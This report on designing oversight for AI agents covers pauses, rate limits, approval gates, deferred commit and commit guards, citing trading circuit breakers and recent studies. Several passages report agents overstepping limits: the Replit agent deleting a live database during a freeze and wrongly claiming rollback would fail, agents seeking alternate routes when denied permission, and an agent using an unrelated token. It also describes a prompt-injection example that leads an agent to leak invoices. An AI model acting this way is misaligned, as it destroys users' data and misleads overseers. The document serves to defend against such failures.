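CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to place the orders that led to the recovery. CME Group had an interest in defending its own safeguard, but the timing of the sales supports its account. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the investor's program kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on that seller stopping.

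The evidence is still weak, because nobody knows how the price would have moved without the pause. FIA reported that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but that far fewer orders were waiting in the market than before. The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

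Few people could have reconsidered a trade in five seconds, so other trading programs and the auction that reopened the market probably accounted for much of the response. A five-second pause can therefore help a market full of automated buyers without helping one person supervising an agent.

US stock exchanges later introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved too quickly. Advisers to the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Pausing too readily could also interrupt trading often. Paddrik and colleagues cite 18,520 smaller flash crashes in single securities between 2006 and 2012, or roughly ten per trading day.

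Longer interruptions can create a backlog. In March 2020, price limits repeatedly interrupted overnight trading in the E-mini. Optiver's *Market-wide circuit breakers* argues that this left many traders unable to reduce their risks. Once normal trading resumed, volume in S&P 500 products jumped to nearly three times the quarter's hourly average. Optiver is a trading firm that earns money when markets are open, so it has an interest in opposing interruptions. Still, a similar backlog could build up if requests keep arriving while an agent is paused. The agent should then restart under a rate limit, or it will send everything at once.

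### Held payments and delayed deletions

Banks usually delay only the transfers they find suspicious. Under British rules in force since October 2024, a bank that has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days to contact the customer or the police. This counts as a delay here because the money has not yet left.

But a bank may not suspect an agent's mistakes, because a wrong refund looks like any other refund. The shop would need its own delay on all refunds, or at least on unusual ones.

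Email services offer much less time. Gmail's "undo send" holds a message for at most 30 seconds, which is too short for an owner who may need 95. An owner who wants longer has to make the agent leave its messages in an outbox.

Cloud providers often delay deletion by days. Amazon's key management service, which stores the keys that unlock customers' encrypted data, waits 7 to 30 days before destroying a key. The key stops working immediately, so any program that needs it fails while the owner can still cancel the deletion. This makes a mistake much easier to find than if the key kept working until the last day.

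Grace periods do not suit all data. When a company deletes a customer's records at the customer's request, or removes a file of stolen passwords from a public website, it does not want the data to stay recoverable for a month. It can block access immediately and keep a locked copy for a short time, but that copy is still a risk.

### Deliberate pacing in software development

Coding agents raise a slower version of the same problem. An agent may choose a component and then write thousands of lines that depend on it before a developer looks. Nothing irreversible has happened, but changing the choice now means redoing the work. Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, propose adjusting when an agent proceeds so that people can still influence such decisions. They give three ways to do this:

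- pause the agent before it carries out a consequential decision;
- postpone the work that follows until a person has finished reviewing;
- change when the agent presents its intermediate results.

Reichel and colleagues base the idea on a review of 20 sources, 8 of them academic and 12 blogs or other informal writing. Nearly all discuss developers who choose to write code slowly. They think about a feature while they write it. With an agent, the thinking and the writing no longer happen together, because the agent can build the feature in minutes while a person still needs time to decide whether anyone wants it.

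The paper does not recommend slowing everything. If the agent interrupts a developer too early, the developer may not know enough to decide, and frequent interruptions take up attention. Some of the 20 sources also point out that a company in a fast-moving market may have to release software quickly.

Reichel and colleagues have not tested this proposal. They plan to compare continuous monitoring, pauses before important decisions, and review afterward, measuring how well developers understand and change what the agent does. Until someone runs such a trial, the best evidence on whether people use extra time well comes from experiments with AI advice.

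### Whether people think while they wait

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people who had faced one of the three obstacles. The obstacles did not differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work no better than a button. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

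Making people wait after they see an AI's advice can help too. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, had people answer science questions with a simulated AI and rate their trust in it after each one. When trust was above 8 out of 10, some participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before giving their own. These participants accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers. They also received a request to consider the advice carefully, which may have helped as much as the wait.

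When trust in the AI was low, Srinivasan and Thomason also showed people a message for 10 seconds before the answer, saying that the AI was thinking. It did not improve people's decisions. This tested whether people would stop rejecting good advice, so a wait before an answer might still reduce blind acceptance.

A delay can also make people think more highly of an AI's answer. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested 240 people with a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each reply. The delay did not change how people used the chatbot, but those who waited 9 or 20 seconds rated its replies as more thoughtful. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and only 5 described using the time productively. The experiment did not measure whether people caught mistakes,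 but an owner who sees a 95-second countdown might assume that the agent is checking its work.

More thought does not guarantee better judgment either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more at stake took longer to decide and, if anything, deferred more often to an AI that was wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three ways of making them think first failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes research showing that people also tend to dislike the methods that work best. A company's staff may therefore look for ways to skip them.

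None of these experiments involved a person supervising an agent that was about to act, but they suggest that a delay should begin once the person can see the proposed action, and that the person should have something specific to do during it. The owner of the email agent could be asked, for example, whether any of the 14 waiting messages came from a customer. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) similarly treats questions, stated assumptions and pauses as useful ways to slow a conversation. When the researchers asked engineering students to slow a conversation down, the students mostly chose questions. The paper's tests used annotated conversations and simulated users, so they do not show how well these methods would work on a busy supervisor.

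### How slowing fails

A delay helps only if someone knows it has started. At Knight Capital, warnings sat in inboxes for 89 minutes. The alert should therefore go to a person whose job is to answer it, and then to someone else if that person does not respond. If the action is dangerous enough, the software should not proceed until someone approves it, which turns the delay into an approval gate.

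An agent can get around a rate limit by splitting its work among helper agents. If each helper may delete six messages a minute, ten helpers can delete 60. The agent may do this just to finish faster, without intending to evade the limit. The gateway should therefore apply one limit to all agents on the account combined.

Waiting also makes information stale. Suppose the refund agent orders a refund at 10:00 with an hour's delay, and at 10:20 the customer phones and an employee refunds the money by hand. At 11:00 the customer gets a second refund. The software should check the order again just before it pays, and cancel the refund if anything has changed. This adds a step that can fail, but a long delay is risky without it.

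In trading, information can go stale in less than a second. Kirilenko and colleagues found that when high-frequency traders were net buyers in one second, prices rose in the next and stayed higher for the following 20 seconds. They link this to theories in which fast traders profit from prices that slower traders have not yet updated. An agent that waited 95 seconds for its owner to check each offer would repeatedly lose money to such traders.

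A firm that slows its agents when its competitors do not may lose business to them. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated agents that searched for useful discoveries. In a purely digital setting, a highly capable agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When some steps required authorization, it finished only 2.8 times as fast, because a fixed wait takes up a larger share of a fast agent's time.

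Luuk presents this as a reason to require authorization at critical points. It also means the company with the best agent has the strongest reason to avoid a delay, because it has the most to lose from one. The simulation used invented values, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a real market. An exchange avoids the problem by pausing everyone at once, and a payment network could do the same by applying one waiting period to all its members.

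### When the delay does the damage

Slowing an agent can increase harm when the agent's job is to stop a threat from outside. Suppose a security agent detects malicious software that spreads from an office computer to another machine every ten seconds. If the agent has to wait 95 seconds before disconnecting the first computer, nine more become infected. A rate limit of one disconnection a minute would be worse, since six machines would become infected for every one the agent isolated.

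The security team can sort the agent's actions by how easy they are to reverse. Disconnecting a computer interrupts one person's work, and the team can reconnect it in minutes, so the agent should do it immediately and report afterward. Wiping the computer's disk may destroy files and evidence, and it can wait once the computer is offline. Disconnecting a hospital's monitoring system is harder to classify because both acting and waiting could hurt patients, so the hospital has to decide in advance which is worse.

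For the same reason, a stop command should never wait behind a delay or count toward a rate limit. If the email agent's owner sends the stop command through the same queue that delays the deletions, the command will arrive 95 seconds late, after every waiting deletion has gone through.

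## Choosing which actions must wait for approval

An approval gate, unlike a delay, protects people even if nobody is watching, because the agent must wait until a person approves the specific action. But people who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests, so gates should cover only the few actions that need them.

Before the agent runs, someone has to choose which actions must wait for approval. According to CyberScoop, the security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) advised in May 2026 that system designers should make this choice, not the agent. An agent that misjudges an action may also misjudge whether it needs approval.

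### Sorting actions with four questions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's official framework for agents, from the regulator IMDA, likewise calls for human approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. Four questions turn this advice into a procedure:

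1. **Can anyone undo it?** Name the person who would do so, and estimate the time and cost.
2. **How much could one call touch?** Use the most that the agent's permissions allow, not the usual amount. A tool that normally deletes one file may also accept a whole folder.
3. **Who is affected?** A mistake in the user's own draft costs the user some time. Customers and colleagues did not choose the agent and may not know that it made the mistake.
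4. **How fast does harm follow?** If harm would come before anyone noticed and undid the action, treat the action as irreversible.

If someone can undo an action before it does harm, the agent can go ahead. If the possible harm is small, the agent can go ahead under a cap, a delay or a grace period. Other actions must wait for approval, and the designer should simply remove any tool the agent doesn't need. For a small online shop, the results might be:

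| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Most that one call touches | Who is affected | When harm follows | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the product list | Nothing to undo | One file | Nobody | Never | Run |
| Edit a copy of the website | Yes | The copy | Nobody | Never | Run |
| Draft an email | Yes | One draft | Nobody | Never | Run |
| Change a live price | Yes, except for orders already placed | One product | Customers | Minutes | Run within 10% of the old price |
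| Refund a customer | Sometimes | One order | One customer | Seconds | Run up to $50 |
| Delete old order records | Yes, from a separate backup | All orders | Shop, customers | Hours | Run with a grace period |
| Email one customer | No | One person | That customer | Seconds | Wait, unless it is a standard notice |
| Email all customers | No | 5,000 people | Customers | Seconds | Wait |
| Pay an invoice | Rarely | The bank balance | Shop, supplier | Seconds | Wait if the supplier or amount is unusual |
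| Delete a backup | No | All orders | Shop, customers | When the shop next needs it | Wait |

The harm from deleting a backup may come months later. Slow harm usually leaves people time to act, but here nothing looks wrong until the shop needs the backup, and by then it is too late.

Existing systems often rely on just one of these questions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing where agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely but must ask before changing anything else in the home directory, because they could otherwise change their own permission settings. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* sorts tasks by who is affected and lets the agent work alone unless a task involves other teams.

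### The same deletion can be mild or final

Whether anyone can undo a deletion depends on the system around it. Suppose the agent deletes the shop's order database at 3 p.m.

- If another company holds a copy from midnight that the agent cannot access, the shop loses 15 hours of orders and can probably rebuild them from payment records.
- If the only copy is on the same disk, the shop may lose everything.
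- If the copy is elsewhere but the agent has the password, the agent may delete that too.
- If nobody has ever tried to restore the copy, the owner doesn't know whether it works.

The command is identical in all four cases, so a sorting table applies to only one system, and someone has to revise it whenever the backups or permissions change. At PocketOS, whether the deletion came with a grace period even depended on whether it was made through the hosting company's website or its API.

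Making an action reversible is often better than requiring approval for it. For example, once a shop has a separate, tested backup, its agent can delete old records without asking, and the owner has fewer requests to read.

### Why an instruction is not a gate

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an agent from the coding platform Replit. The project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had violated explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

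The freeze evidently did not block the agent's access to the database. Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that summarizes email should instead have a connection that can only read email. Similarly, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced after the deletion that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, which protects the live data even if the agent ignores its instructions.

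An approval gate needs the same kind of enforcement. For the shop's invoices, a gateway like the email agent's could provide it:

1. The agent, which has no bank password of its own, sends the gateway a payment request.
2. The gateway sees that the supplier is new, and stores the exact request.
3. It shows the owner the supplier, account number and amount.
4. If the owner approves, the gateway sends the stored request to the bank. If the agent changes any detail, the owner has to approve it again.

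Without the last step, the agent could get approval for one payment and make another.

The agent may also find a way around the gate. Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, described agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database when their task is to upgrade it. If such an agent learns it lacks permission, it looks for another way to do the same thing, according to the technology news site The Next Web. Brandwine got much better results by also explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live service. Adding an explanation to a gate is useful, but the agent can still ignore the explanation.

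The safest place for a gate is therefore the service that carries out the action. PocketOS's agent used a token from an unrelated file, so it could have bypassed a gate that covered only its usual tools. If the hosting company had required a person to confirm every deletion, that requirement would have applied whichever token the agent used.

Someone also has to give the gate a list of dangerous tools. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort tools into categories from their descriptions. In simulations, rules that blocked whole categories failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. A company that relies on a gate should have a person check the list.

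### How often people approve without reading

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is not enough to conclude that users approve them without checking. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine plans more closely, though they may also reject a harmless plan because they prefer a different approach.

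A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published these results to explain why new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans would use the automated check by default from August 14. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But people who check an agent all day may do no better than the testers, since people get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them.

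People do much better when harmful requests are common and they know to look for them. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analyzed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which about a third of the commands were threats. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats. Yan had people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Those who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. The tasks differed too much to attribute the whole gap to the rarity of threats, but an ordinary working day is more like Anthropic's experiment than the game.

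Developers who are careful about code are not necessarily careful about approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than others, so warnings alone may not help much.

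Some people turn off approval prompts altogether. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without prompts.

In June 2026 Brandwine said that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He advised using human approval "judiciously, where you absolutely need it", according to *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and benefits if customers drop human checks. After outages, Amazon itself introduced extra reviews by senior engineers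 for changes made with AI, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. These reviews are consistent with Brandwine's advice if they are few and the engineers have time for them.

### Two hundred approvals a day or five

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, and one action every 20 working days is harmful. The owner could check all 200 or only the five most dangerous. Each check would take 33 seconds, as in an experiment with detailed approval screens. The owner would refuse harmful requests at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, which were 17% for the first 50 requests each day and 5% after that.

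| | 200 approvals a day | 5 approvals a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent checking | 110 minutes | Under 3 minutes |
| Average gap between requests in an eight-hour day | 2.4 minutes | 96 minutes |
| Requests per harmful one | 4,000 | 100 |
| Share of harmful requests refused | 8% | 17% |

If all the harmful actions are among the five, the owner still stops only about two of the year's 12, up from one, so cutting the number of requests is not enough. But the owner can spend three minutes on each of five requests and finish in 15 minutes, whereas doing the same for 200 would take ten hours. If the extra time and better information raised the refusal rate to 60%, the owner would stop seven of the 12. Even if two of the 12 no longer needed approval, the owner would stop six of the other ten.

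However, fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then received 11 requests on average instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the requests that went beyond the task, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups did not see exactly the same requests. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that the rules were protecting them.

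### What the approver must see

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in the file. An approver needs to know what the action will do, to what, and which part of it nobody can undo. At PocketOS, a useful request might have read:

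- **Effect:** delete one storage volume immediately.
- **Target:** the live customer database, along with its backups.
- **Cannot be undone:** customers cannot restore a volume deleted this way.
- **The user's instructions:** routine work in the staging environment.
- **Evidence:** the hosting company's records show that the live system is using this volume.

Anyone who read this approval request would probably have refused it. The facts in the request should come from the hosting company and the harness rather than from the agent, which thought it was fixing a problem in staging. In the Replit case, the agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw logs for the same reason.

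An action can also look harmless until the approver knows what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient, and nothing in the request reveals that the file contains individual invoices.

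To test what helps, Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's rules. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55% | 92% | 16 |
| Exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 |
| Details, original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 |
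| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 86% | 33 |

With more information, people made substantially fewer mistakes, but they took about twice as long and refused a few more legitimate requests. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each. Even with the best screen, people approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden requests, so a company should not rely on approval alone for its most dangerous actions.

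The evidence for these screens comes from a recorder that logs the agent's actual calls and traces which files were used to produce others. It never uses the agent's own description. If it cannot trace a file's origin, it reports the result as unknown, and the strict version of the system blocks the action.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting people reject an entire approach as well as a single action, so that an agent refused permission to delete a database does not try to empty it instead. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, as a "don't ask again" button does, because the person may just be tired.

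### Holding one action while the rest continues

An agent can keep doing other work while one request waits for approval. Nannini and colleagues propose that the software trace which planned actions depend on the result of the held action, and pause only those. Once the person decides, the software checks the paused actions again before running them, because circumstances may have changed. If each request stopped all the agent's work, they argue, approvals would become a bottleneck and organizations would respond by cutting back oversight.

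Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $50 without approval, and one of its 14 refunds is for $300. The gateway holds that refund and the two steps that depend on it, the note in the order record and the email to the customer. The other 13 customers get their refunds within about four minutes, even if the owner is away for an hour.

Actions can also depend on each other without using each other's results. If the shop has only $400 left for refunds that week, the 13 small refunds could use up the money before the owner approves the large one. The gateway should set aside $300 while that request waits.

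### Whether gates defeat the purpose of an agent

Gardhouse and colleagues note that oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own. This is a strong objection to requiring approval for every action. Anthropic reports that business users of its automated check deliver about 25% more code changes, although this may be because the most productive developers adopted it sooner.

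The objection is much weaker if only five actions out of 200 need approval, which takes the owner 15 minutes a day at three minutes each. An automated check can review the other 195, though it will miss some harmful actions. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Limits may even encourage delegation. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents' actions should be bounded, observable or reversible.

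For some jobs, though, the objection holds. If an agent's only task is to write individual replies to customers, nearly every useful action is an email that can't be taken back. Someone would have to read each email before approving it, which may take almost as long as writing it. The shop could let the agent send standard notices without approval and hold only replies that promise money or answer a complaint. If that still leaves too many to read, the shop has to accept some wrong emails or not use an agent for the job.

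### When nobody answers

If nobody answers the request, the gateway should not carry out the action. Nobody can undo these actions, so treating silence as consent would remove the protection when no one is watching. The gateway can send the request to a second person after, say, 30 minutes. The request should also expire, because an invoice that was unpaid on Tuesday may have been paid by Friday. Once it expires, the agent has to ask again with current information.

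Doing nothing can also cause harm. Nannini and colleagues say providers should document the consequences of not acting, including any deadlines. Suppose the shop's website will go offline at midnight unless someone pays a $180 hosting bill from a new supplier. The owner could decide in advance that the agent may pay that supplier up to $200 if nobody has replied by 10 p.m. The shop needs a second person who can be reached that evening in case there is a deadline nobody foresaw or an amount the owner would not approve in advance.

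## Holding a task's effects until they have been reviewed

An approval gate interrupts a person for every risky action. With deferred commit, the agent carries out the whole task on provisional copies while the software queues all outside effects. If the finished result passes a check, the software applies the changes and releases the queued effects; otherwise, it discards the copies and empties the queue.

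Suppose an agent has to reorganize a company's shared folders and email 40 employees about where their files are now. It works on a copy of the folders, and the emails wait in a queue. The agent finishes in three minutes. Four hours later, a manager looks through the reorganized copy, sees that the payroll files are in a folder everyone can open, and rejects the result. The real folders haven't changed, and nobody has received an email.

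Four hours is far too slow for live intervention, but it was fast enough here because the manager could prevent the damage at any point before releasing the result. Holding the result lets the agent work at full speed and still gives the reviewer as long as the task allows.

### Transactions, rollback and compensation

Deferred commit borrows the idea of a transaction from databases. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. When a bank moves $100 between two accounts, it subtracts the money from one and adds it to the other in a single transaction. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the database performs a rollback, which restores both balances.

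If the accounts are in separate databases, the bank can use two-phase commit. A coordinating program first has each database prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If both do, the program has them commit. Otherwise, both roll back.

Agents mostly act on services that cannot provide such a guarantee. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't support two-phase commit. Once such a service has acted, the only remedy may be compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a refund for a payment.

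Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. If the flight booking fails, software can cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot take back the email. Their system, Atomix, therefore makes the reservations immediately and holds the email until the whole trip is settled. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

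To test this, they ran 500 trials in which something went wrong and an email should not have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation afterward | 400 |
| Restoring an earlier state and trying again | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out. Two older techniques matched Atomix's zero, but only after developers wrote special code for the email tool. The last row shows how much the result depends on someone correctly specifying which actions are irreversible.

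### How Cordon checks a whole task

As in the auditor example, some problems appear only when someone reviews several steps together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's entire task before any of it takes effect. In the paper's main example, an agent investigates an outage. It reads application logs that happen to contain an API key, runs commands to summarize the failures, writes a note on how to fix them, and prepares a message to the on-call team on Slack, a workplace chat service.

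Each step looks reasonable alone, but together they put information from a file containing a secret into a message to an outside service.

Cordon handles the task in three phases. In the **prepare** phase, it intercepts each tool call before the call takes effect. It writes the agent's note to a private copy of the workspace, where the agent can read it as if it were in the real one. It puts the Slack message in a queue that Chen and colleagues call the effect outbox. Cordon also records which results the agent used to produce others, which links the log to the summary and the summary to the message.

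In the **validate** phase, Cordon compares this trail, the file changes and the waiting messages with the user's instructions, the agent's permissions and the company's rules. It finds a path from a secret to a destination that isn't allowed to receive secrets. The rule applies even if the summary no longer contains the key, since an agent could have reworded or encoded it. A rule this broad may also block summaries that reveal nothing, and a person would then have to review them.

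The last phase is **commit or abort**. If the task passes, Cordon copies the file changes into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the private copy, cancels the messages and keeps a record of what happened. When a rule requires a person's approval, it covers only one action, one destination and one period of time. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

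### What the Cordon tests measured

Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, such as a routine-looking command that secretly changed a security setting and a cleanup that deleted far too many files. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Defenses adapted from existing ones stopped 14 before commit, detected 5 afterward and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

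The comparison probably overstates Cordon's advantage, because its developers designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that its rules address and built simplified versions of the competing defenses. The sample is also small enough that a system that stopped only 94% of such cases would still get a perfect score about one time in sixteen. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

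In 15 trials, Cordon rolled back a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue correctly every time. The best of three methods based on Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, took 21.74 milliseconds and let the agent continue correctly in 12 of the 15. These times apply only to changes on the agent's own computer.

The average workflow took 25.6 seconds without Cordon. Not counting the wait for approval, Cordon reduced this by 24.6 to 27.9%, partly by ending unsafe runs early. With the wait included and every request approved, the average rose to 31.4 seconds, 22.7% longer than without Cordon. These figures imply a wait of about 12 seconds per workflow, but a person reviewing an unfamiliar task could easily take several minutes.

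The largest omission in the tests is a human reviewer. Preset policies determined which held actions to approve or reject, so the tests show that Cordon can hold a task for review, but not how well a person would review it.

### How well people review finished work

Extra time does not guarantee a good review. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined 71 cases in which people worked with a coding agent whose output had a hidden defect. In one task, they asked the agent to add up a customer's charges and refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the error. Participants considered the risks in the task's requirements in only 40 of the 71 cases, and even those who saw evidence of the defect did not always deal with it. They did better in a second round, so practice may help.

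A better display may not be enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people missed small but important errors when they read a detailed log of an agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

Deferred commit at least gives the reviewer something to test. The manager can open the new folders with an ordinary employee's access and see which files are visible. With only a log of file movements, the manager would have to work this out. Before anyone reviews the result, the software can also compare totals, such as the number of files before and after the move.

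### When the facts change before the commit

A finished result can become wrong while it waits for review. Suppose that at noon an agent prepares to delete an unused file, and a manager approves the deletion at 4 p.m. If a colleague started using the file at 3 p.m., the manager has approved a decision based on outdated facts.

*Authority at Commit Time* (Salas, 2026) suggests treating an agent's finished work as a proposal. When the proposal is ready to commit, a central service compares the facts, rules and software versions the agent relied on with the current ones. If anything relevant has changed, the service rejects the proposal and the agent redoes the affected work. The agent may produce something different the second time, so the manager would have to review the work again.

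The comparison should come after the manager's approval, because anything that changes between the comparison and the commit can go unnoticed. Even then, a gap remains while the software sends the approved action, but it usually lasts a fraction of a second rather than the four hours the manager took.

The software also has to determine which changes matter. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) tested several commit guards, which are checks that run just before a change takes effect. They used 16 operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, on a real database. In each scripted trial, the agent requested an action that was correct given what it had seen. In most trials, another program then changed something before that action took effect.

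One operation makes a saved copy of some data live after the copy has passed its checks. The operation becomes unsafe if the copy then fails a new check, but it stays safe if someone only updates an audit field in the same record. The three main guards checked for different things.

| What the guard checks | Harmless changes that blocked a safe action | Unsafe writes in 3,520 trials | Unlisted hazards stopped, out of 5 |
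|---|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | 100% | 0 | 3 |
| Has this record changed? | 80% | 0 | 3 |
| Do the listed safety conditions still hold? | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With no guard, 45.5% of the trials ended in an unsafe write. Checking the listed conditions clearly worked best against hazards the developers had anticipated, but it missed all five that they had deliberately left off the list, such as an expired approval. The cruder guards stopped three of these five because they detected that the record had changed, though not why the change mattered.

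A company could therefore use different guards for different actions. If an action is easy to reverse, checking its listed conditions is probably enough and avoids sending harmless changes back to the reviewer. The company may prefer to block an irreversible action whenever the record has changed, even though this means more reviews, and too many reviews would bring back approval fatigue.

The researchers chose the mix of changes, so the 80% figure does not estimate how often such a guard would block safe work in practice. The same is true of the results in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026), where a guard that rejected every changed version made an agent redo all 84,000 actions that were still safe. A more selective guard allowed all 84,000 and released no unsafe actions, but it had complete information about what each action depended on.

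Zheng and colleagues also found several ways to get a sensible guard wrong:

- **Trusting the model's version number.** Some models wrote down the wrong version, which sometimes matched the new one by chance. This allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the software recorded the version itself, there were none. The models were small, so larger ones may copy the number more reliably, but there is little reason to depend on them for it.
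- **Checking first and writing later.** A separate check failed as often as no check at all when the researchers timed the change to fall between the check and the write. With random timing, it failed in at most 0.2% of attempts.
- **Looking at only one record.** Two of the unlisted hazards involved information stored elsewhere, and every guard in the table missed them. For the file that someone had started using, adding a check of the other records worked reliably only when both programs had to lock the file's record first.

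Agents also need a useful explanation when a guard blocks them. Agents that were told only that the version had changed tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time, compared with 1.6% for agents that were told which condition had failed and shown the current value. The guard can block these repeated attempts too, but when there are fewer of them, a gap in the guard is less likely to let an unsafe action through.

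An action may also do more than the reviewer approved, even if nothing else has changed. A command to delete one customer might also remove that customer's invoices. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes a program that compares the actual changes with the approved ones before committing them. It rejected the mismatched changes in all 39 combinations of task and fault that the researchers tested, and allowed every run without a fault.

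### Other designs and their record in practice

Researchers have also used transactions to make agents faster or more accurate. *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts the four standard database guarantees to agents. A task's effects should appear together or not at all (atomicity), satisfy its requirements (consistency), stay separate from other agents' unfinished work (isolation) and survive a crash (durability).

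One team's agent analyzes data in cycles. In each cycle, it explores the data, runs code and validates the result, partly by measuring how confident a small model is in the code with and without the evidence the agent has collected. If the result fails, the system discards the attempt so that it cannot mislead the agent later. On a benchmark of 104 tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for the same model in Claude Code. When the researchers let failed attempts stay in the agent's memory and workspace, its score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%.

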